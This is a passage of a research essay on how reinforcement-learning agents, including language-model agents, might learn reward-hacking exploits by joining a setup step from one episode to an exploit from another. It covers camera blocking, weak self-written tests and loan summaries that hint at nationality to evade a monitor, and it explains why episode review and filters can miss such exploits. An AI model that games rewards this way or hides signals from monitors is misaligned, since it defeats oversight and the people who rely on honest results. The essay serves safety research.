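Opryshko and colleagues found a related problem. After the filter rejected a transition, it sometimes missed another exploiting transition later in the same episode, because the memory no longer contained a connected path from the start to that point. They therefore restart the episode after every rejection. Restarting doesn't help if the agent first encounters the exploit after an accident puts it in w, before it has recorded any setup.

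Rocks and Diamonds comes closest to testing an exploit that needs a setup step, since the agent must flip the switch before rocks become valuable. The filter worked there by rejecting the transitions in which the agent pushed rocks. But the agent could flip the switch and deliver a rock in the same episode, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the two steps occur in separate episodes.

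### What a review of recorded episodes can miss

People can also filter data by reading through the episodes before training. There is a simple argument that this cannot reveal a stitched exploit:

1. No recorded episode contains both the setup and the exploit.
2. The reviewer judges each episode by what happened in it.
3. No single episode looks bad enough to remove.
4. The learner can join the setup to the exploit using only the recorded data.

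The reviewer can then approve every episode, and the agent can still learn the exploit.

The conclusion follows, but the assumption that no single episode looks bad will often be false. In the 110 episodes, ten agents collected a reward of 3 that they didn't deserve. A reviewer who noticed this could delete those episodes or correct the reward, and the agent would stay honest, even if the setup didn't look suspicious. The assumption is more plausible when the undeserved reward looks like a sensor fault, or when the agents reached w by a slow route and their total returns were ordinary.

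A reviewer could also check all the episodes together by building a graph of the recorded transitions and searching it for the path with the highest return. In the example, this would immediately find the setup followed by the exploit. The search is harder with camera images or text, because the reviewer has to guess which states the learner will treat as the same. Alternatively, the reviewer could train the agent in isolation and inspect the actions whose learned values are much higher than any return that followed them.

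The most practical reply is that the agent will soon reveal the exploit by using it. Once the agent acts on its new preference, the first new episode from s0 contains the whole sequence and returns 2.9. If that happens in a simulator or a supervised trial, the engineers can correct the reward and retrain.

An agent trained offline may carry out its first complete exploit after deployment, in the real world, where the damage can be permanent. If a developer deploys a thousand copies at once, they may all finish their first episode before anyone has reviewed one. Trials can also fail to reveal the exploit if they leave out something its setup requires, such as a loose box near the camera.

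People may also see the episode and fail to recognise the exploit. It may interfere with the evidence, as blocking the camera does in Camera Dropbox, or it may look like a clever strategy. Farquhar and colleagues note that when an agent earns a high reward in a way nobody understands, people can't always tell whether it has found a better solution or a flaw in the reward. Legitimate stitching also produces unfamiliar behaviour with high returns, so this problem would come up often.

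Farquhar and colleagues point out that even after someone recognises the exploit, the designers must find a fix that doesn't break the agent, then replace the running system, all before serious harm occurs. They think this is realistic for current systems but may not be for more capable ones.

### No experiment withholds the complete exploit

No published experiment appears to test whether an agent learns to combine the parts of an exploit when its training data contains those parts but no complete example. Existing datasets include complete exploits. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,632 complete exploits by language models in 331 computer tasks, along with 2,352 legitimate attempts. *SimHack* (2026) records training runs in which models were free to use loopholes in programming problems, such as tests they could overwrite.

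Experiments with harmless goals, such as the drawer task of Singh and colleagues, come closer. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) describes another, in which a value learner was trained on randomly generated schedules. The best schedules from the random policy had an average gap of 28.16 percent, where lower is better, and the learned policy reduced this to 10.68 percent. The paper calls this result consistent with stitching, since no dataset of practical size is likely to contain a complete optimal schedule. However, the experiment did not deliberately remove good schedules from the training data, and a better result alone does not prove that the learner joined segments from different episodes.

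Reacher may contain an accidental case. Opryshko and colleagues report that the ordinary learner consistently discovers the bonus when the arm's target happens to lie inside the bonus region. The arm goes there for a legitimate reason and receives the bonus of 50. In later episodes, it has to leave its target and move to that region to collect the bonus, and this move resembles a setup. But the agent kept collecting new data, so ordinary exploration could explain the result just as well.

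A small change to Camera Dropbox would make it a proper test of stitching. In the published version, every episode starts with a clear view, so the agent can reach the state with a blocked camera only by blocking it. An experimenter could start some episodes with a box already in front of the camera and record agents that push both boxes into the hole. The rest of the data would come from ordinary starts, including episodes in which the agent blocks the camera but never scores twice. A Q-learner and a Monte Carlo learner would train on this fixed dataset, and both would then start with a clear view. If only the Q-learner blocked the camera and pushed in both boxes, and it stopped doing so after retraining without the blocked starts, stitching would be the most likely explanation.

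## Whether language-model agents are trained in a way that stitches

Gridworlds and simulated robots have compact states that an agent can reach by several routes. A language-model agent acts by writing text, and its state is usually everything it has read and written so far. Its ability to stitch a setup to an exploit depends on whether training passes value from later steps to earlier ones, and whether different episodes ever share a state.

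Much current training does not pass value between steps. GRPO and similar methods compare several attempts at one task and give every step of an attempt the same credit, based only on that attempt's final reward. The survey *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) notes that value-based methods such as Q-learning are not a primary component of the usual training frameworks. But some methods do bootstrap, and several from 2026 explicitly join episodes.

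### Critics that score every token

PPO, when applied to a language model, usually trains a second network alongside the policy. This critic estimates the return to expect from the text so far. Each token, a word or part of a word, counts as an action, and its credit is

A_t = δ_t + λδ_{t+1} + λ²δ_{t+2} + …

where δ_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t), without discounting. As before, λ runs from one-step bootstrapping at 0 to the observed return at 1.

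A common setting is λ = 0.95, at which the target extends about 20 tokens ahead on average. A reward that arrives 100 tokens later has a direct weight of about 0.006. An early token in a long answer therefore gets nearly all its credit through the critic.

*VAPO* (2025), a ByteDance method for long mathematical reasoning, sets λ separately for the critic and the policy. The critic learns from observed returns (λ = 1), because bootstrapped estimates became badly biased over long answers. The policy uses λ = 1 − 1/(0.05 l), where l is the length of the answer in tokens. For an answer of 2,000 tokens, λ is 0.99, so the policy's target extends about 100 tokens ahead, and the final reward's direct weight in the first token's target is about two billionths.

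A critic trained on observed returns can still join episodes, but only once. In the 110 episodes, with λ = 0 for the policy, the setup's target would be 0.4, as in TD evaluation. But in the chain of three setups, the exploit's value would reach only the last setup, because the returns recorded from the earlier waypoints never include the exploit. A bootstrapped critic would pass some of that value back to the first setup.

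PPO also keeps collecting new episodes, so the agent could learn the exploit through exploration instead, as a Monte Carlo learner does.

### Text histories almost never meet

These calculations assume that different episodes pass through the same w. In *VAPO*'s formulation, the state is the prompt plus every token so far, and an action adds one more token. Two answers to the same prompt share a state only as long as they are identical. If they had a 90 percent chance of agreeing on each token, the chance that they still agreed after 100 tokens would be about 1 in 38,000.

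Once two answers to the same prompt differ, they never reach the same state again, because the difference stays in the text. The recorded answers therefore form a tree, in which every path from the prompt to an ending is an answer the model wrote. Tabular Q-learning could find the best of these answers but could not stitch parts of them into a new one.

Any join between trajectories must therefore come from a network that treats different histories as alike, which makes it a case of generalised stitching. A critic might learn to ignore the steps that produced a file's current contents, but it might also learn that those steps matter. If every recorded transcript with a setup ended in tidying, the setup predicts a low return, and a critic that reads the whole transcript can learn that association.

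Experiments with a smaller transformer, which was not a language model, suggest that transformers can overcome the problem. *Scalable In-Context Q-Learning* (2025) trained one on datasets that contained only suboptimal trajectories. With Q-learning, it exceeded the best return in the data on its training tasks, while a version without Q-learning and another supervised method never did. The paper presents this as strong evidence of stitching, but as with the random schedules in *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality*, a better result does not prove that the learner joined segments.

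Summaries could make shared states more common. *One Model, All Roles* (2026) describes MemAgent, which reads a long document in chunks and rewrites a short memory after each one. At every step the model receives only the question, the current chunk and the previous memory. Two runs on the same question that reach the same memory before the same chunk are therefore in the same state, whatever they did earlier. But MemAgent is trained with GRPO, which does not bootstrap values, so training does not pass value estimates between the runs through that state.

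If an agent were trained with both such summaries and a bootstrapped critic, the summaries would supply the shared states and the critic would propagate value through them. Researchers are working on each part. *FOCUS* (2026) concerns learned critics for agents with long tasks, and it cites CompactionRL, which trains agents that compact their context.

### Values for whole turns

An agent's designers can also treat a whole message or command as one action. In an episode of 50 turns with 200 tokens each, value then has to propagate back through 50 steps instead of 10,000.

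Implicit language Q-learning (ILQL, 2022) works token by token. Its target is the reward plus the estimated value of the next state, using the expectile from implicit Q-learning instead of a maximum. ArCHer (2024) uses a critic that evaluates whole turns. The target for a turn is r + γV(s′), where V(s′) is the average value of the actions the current policy would take next.

Taking a true maximum is hard because an agent can write an unlimited number of texts. *QLASS* (2025) gives this as one reason not to apply deep Q-learning directly to language agents. Another is that random text rarely leads to a meaningful reward, so the usual random exploration fails.

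In *Digi-Q*, Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a turn-level critic for an agent that operates Android phones. The state is the log of the interaction so far plus the current screen, and the target is the same as in ArCHer. They first trained a vision-language model to predict whether an action would visibly change the screen, then froze it and used TD learning to train a small network on top of it, about 1 percent of the parameters. To improve the policy, they sampled 16 candidate actions for each recorded state and trained the agent to imitate the one with the highest value, provided it was better than average.

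For web shopping, the policy that collected the fixed dataset of 1,296 trajectories succeeded in 25.0 percent of test tasks. The new agent succeeded in 58.0 percent with a TD critic and 37.5 percent with a Monte Carlo critic. Bai and colleagues attribute the gap to the high variance of Monte Carlo estimates. They also write that the agent's behaviour shows it combining suboptimal data through dynamic programming, but they did not test this by removing complete solutions from the data.

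Predicting changes on the screen might make the network treat histories that end in the same screen as similar, which would help stitching. But the order of training hinders stitching. Bai and colleagues train the critic before they update the policy, so the critic's values seem to describe the starting policy. In the 110 episodes, the agent was still honest in s0 after one such round of improvement.

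Research on turn-level credit continues. *VETTA* (2026), for example, coordinates credit for turns with credit for tokens.

### Merging pages and rooms that look identical

Several methods from 2026 merge identical observations from different attempts into one node of a graph and use the graph to assign credit. They therefore don't depend on a network learning to treat similar situations alike.

*Group-Graph Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) introduces G2PO, a method that merges web pages, room descriptions or the outputs of programming tools into one node when their text matches exactly. A node's value is the average discounted return of all visits to it, and one part of an action's credit is the next node's value minus the current node's. A good action in a failed attempt can therefore get positive step-level credit. With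 a 1.5-billion-parameter model, G2PO succeeded on 95.0 percent of household tasks in the text environment ALFWorld, compared with 72.8 percent for GRPO. In AppWorld, where a larger model works through programming interfaces, the gain was smaller, from 24.8 to 27.6 percent.

*Gated-BEPO* (Yan, Huang et al., 2026) measured how often such merging is possible. On the shopping site WebShop, 80.8 percent of recorded steps at the end of training started from a state with at least two different observed successors. Only 27.5 percent of distinct states had multiple successors, so a fairly small set of common pages accounted for most steps. For ALFWorld, the figures were 72.0 and 49.8 percent. The pages and rooms in transcripts often recur, even if whole transcripts hardly ever do.

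*Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution* (Cheng, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the most explicit form of stitching. Its method, GraphGPO, finds the shortest route from each node to a successful ending, even if the route combines steps from several attempts. In the paper's illustration, a successful attempt takes a detour to a state that a failed attempt reaches in one step before making a mistake. The shortest route starts with the failed attempt's first action and finishes with the successful attempt's last one, so the failed attempt's first action gets more graph-based credit than the first step of the detour.

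The same calculation can favour a setup. Suppose three attempts begin in the same state and a flawed check decides which succeed:

- One covers the sensor in a single step, then tidies up and fails.
- One reaches the covered sensor by a slow route of four steps, then exploits it and passes the check.
- One does the job honestly in three steps and passes.

GraphGPO rewards a step with ω^d, where d is the length of the shortest route to success that begins with that step. With ω = 0.9, the first step gets 0.81 if it is the setup, 0.73 if it is honest work and 0.59 if it starts the slow route. The setup gets the highest reward even though the attempt that contained it failed.

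The full method also adds ordinary credit for the outcome of the whole attempt, with equal weight. In this example, that changes the order. The setup scores about −0.3 and honest work about 0.9 after both parts are standardised. Removing the whole-attempt credit would remove this protection.

Cheng and colleagues did remove it in one experiment, and compared GraphGPO with GiGPO, which also groups identical states but bases each action's credit on the return of its own attempt. The difference gives a rough measure of what routes across attempts contribute:

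| Task | GiGPO, step credit only | GraphGPO, step credit only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ALFWorld | 91.4% | 91.7% |
| WebShop | 73.2% | 75.0% |
| Sokoban | 62.5% | 83.1% |

Only Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, shows a large gain. Each picture shows the complete state and moves have no random effects, so two identical pictures represent the same situation. The result does not isolate the effect of stitching, because the agents kept practising the whole task during training.

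In ALFWorld, two rooms can look the same while the agent carries different objects. Yan and colleagues found that GraphGPO hardly learned from the raw observations, but reached 92.7 percent when the state also included details such as the agent's location and inventory. Calculating values in the graph by averaging over the observed next steps gave a success rate of 90.4 percent, compared with 65.4 percent for taking the best one, though with only one training seed. They suspect that taking the best one amplifies rare transitions and false joins.

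Engineers therefore have reason to prefer averages for performance alone, and averages also make a stitched exploit less attractive at first. As with Peng's Q(λ), this protection fades once the agent exploits more often in w in its later attempts.

All attempts in a group start from the same state, so there must be a second route from that state to the waypoint, such as a slower one or one found by accident. *TIGPO* (2026) keeps each task's graph across policy updates, so routes from earlier attempts remain available. A setup in a new attempt could then get credit from an exploit that an older version of the agent recorded, though the policy still trains only on new attempts.

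The agent must also carry out the exploit after the setup. In the experiments of Cheng and colleagues, the agent's input includes only the two most recent steps of its history. The setup therefore soon drops out of the input, which may then be identical to the input of an agent that arrived by another route.

| Method | Target for an early action | Where episodes can join |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PPO with λ = 0.95 | Mostly the critic's estimates over the next few dozen tokens | Histories the critic treats as alike |
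| *VAPO* | Critic's estimates about 5 percent of the answer later, on average | Histories the critic treats as alike |
| ILQL | Reward plus an expectile value of the next token's state | Histories the network treats as alike |
| ArCHer and Digi-Q | Reward plus the learned value of the next turn | Histories the critic treats as alike |
| G2PO | Average return from the next observation, plus whole-attempt credit | Identical observations |
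| Gated-BEPO | Bootstrapped average values and later corrections, plus whole-attempt credit | Identical observations |
| GraphGPO | Shortest observed route to success, plus whole-attempt credit | Identical states |

### The test-writing experiment

In the test-writing environment of Farquhar and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Flash learned a multi-step exploit, but it didn't need stitching to do so. The model writes tests and then code. A frozen copy of the model scores the tests, and in the reward this score counts a tenth as much as the share of those tests that the code passes.

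Suppose correct tests earn the full score of 0.1, and the model's code would pass half of a thorough set but all of a weak one. Ignoring the small penalty for long code, thorough tests lead to a return of 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6 and weak tests to 0.1 + 1 = 1.1. Ordinary training lets the later reward influence how the model writes its tests. With MONA's one-step horizon, both sets of tests earn the same 0.1.

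The researchers ran each method ten times and evaluated the code on ten to twenty hidden tests per problem. Ordinary training produced a higher observed reward than MONA but worse code. Models trained with either method tried the exploit, but only ordinary training reinforced it.

A model could write weak tests and code that exploits them in the same episode, so it could learn the combination from that episode's return alone. The training used a policy gradient with a second language model as a value estimator and a replay buffer of eight trajectories. Farquhar and colleagues could not share further details of the proprietary training procedure, so it is unclear whether the value estimator bootstrapped.

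They also instructed the model to behave like a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at the task for training to improve it much. They believe this instruction affected what it explored and learned. The result shows that reinforcement learning can strengthen such an exploit, but it is weak evidence of how often a normally prompted model would find one.

A researcher could adapt the environment to test stitching. In the second step, the model receives the problem and the tests it wrote, so the researcher could replace those tests with weak ones and record code that exploits them. In other episodes, the model would write weak tests itself and then fail them. If a turn-level critic trained on this fixed dataset led the model to write weak tests and then exploit them, but training on whole-episode returns did not, stitching would be a plausible explanation.

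A second environment partly shows how an exploit develops. The model rewrites a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects it using only the rewritten text. In the artificial data, nationality always predicts the right decision, and cash flow predicts it 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalises any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of the rewritten text, for example by describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one.

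Farquhar and colleagues examined this exploit by pairing the summaries with a frozen decision-maker. Early in training, the exploit needed little coordination between summary and decision, but the model later found a better version that needed more. This suggests that the two steps adapted to each other over many complete episodes, which differs from joining a finished setup to a finished exploit.

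### Combining known steps by reasoning

A language model can also find an exploit by reasoning from what it learned about sensors, test suites and loopholes before reinforcement learning. For example, it can combine two facts, that a covered camera records nothing and that the task counts every unrecorded delivery, to infer that covering the camera would increase its reward. This inference doesn't require value to propagate between states or any training episode to contain either part of the exploit.

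Some of the protections discussed so far don't block this route. A one-step horizon removes the reward for setting up an exploit, but Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a model may still pursue exploits that its reinforcement learning doesn't directly encourage. Removing episodes that contain exploits from a dataset would not remove what the model learned from books and websites.

*Sample-Efficient Online Learning in LM Agents via Hindsight Trajectory Rewriting* (2025) uses a related ability for training. A language model edits an agent's past episodes into synthetic ones, and may change any part of them, including the goal. Given one record of a setup and another of an exploit, the model could write an episode that joins the two. An engineer could then find the join by reading the episode's text.

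The two routes can also work together. If reasoning leads the model to try the complete exploit even occasionally, the exploit's high return can reinforce the behaviour without any stitching. To tell the routes apart, researchers would need to count how often the model combines the steps before training, and then retrain it without the episodes that show the exploit, as suggested earlier.

Records of exploits by recent models don't include such comparisons. Terminal Wrench, the 2026 collection mentioned earlier, documents thousands of exploits by finished models in computer tasks. Readers can't tell from such logs whether a model reasoned its way to an exploit or learned it through whole-episode returns or a bootstrapped critic. The training runs in SimHack show more of the models' training history, but those models could use the loopholes in full during training, so they didn't need to stitch.
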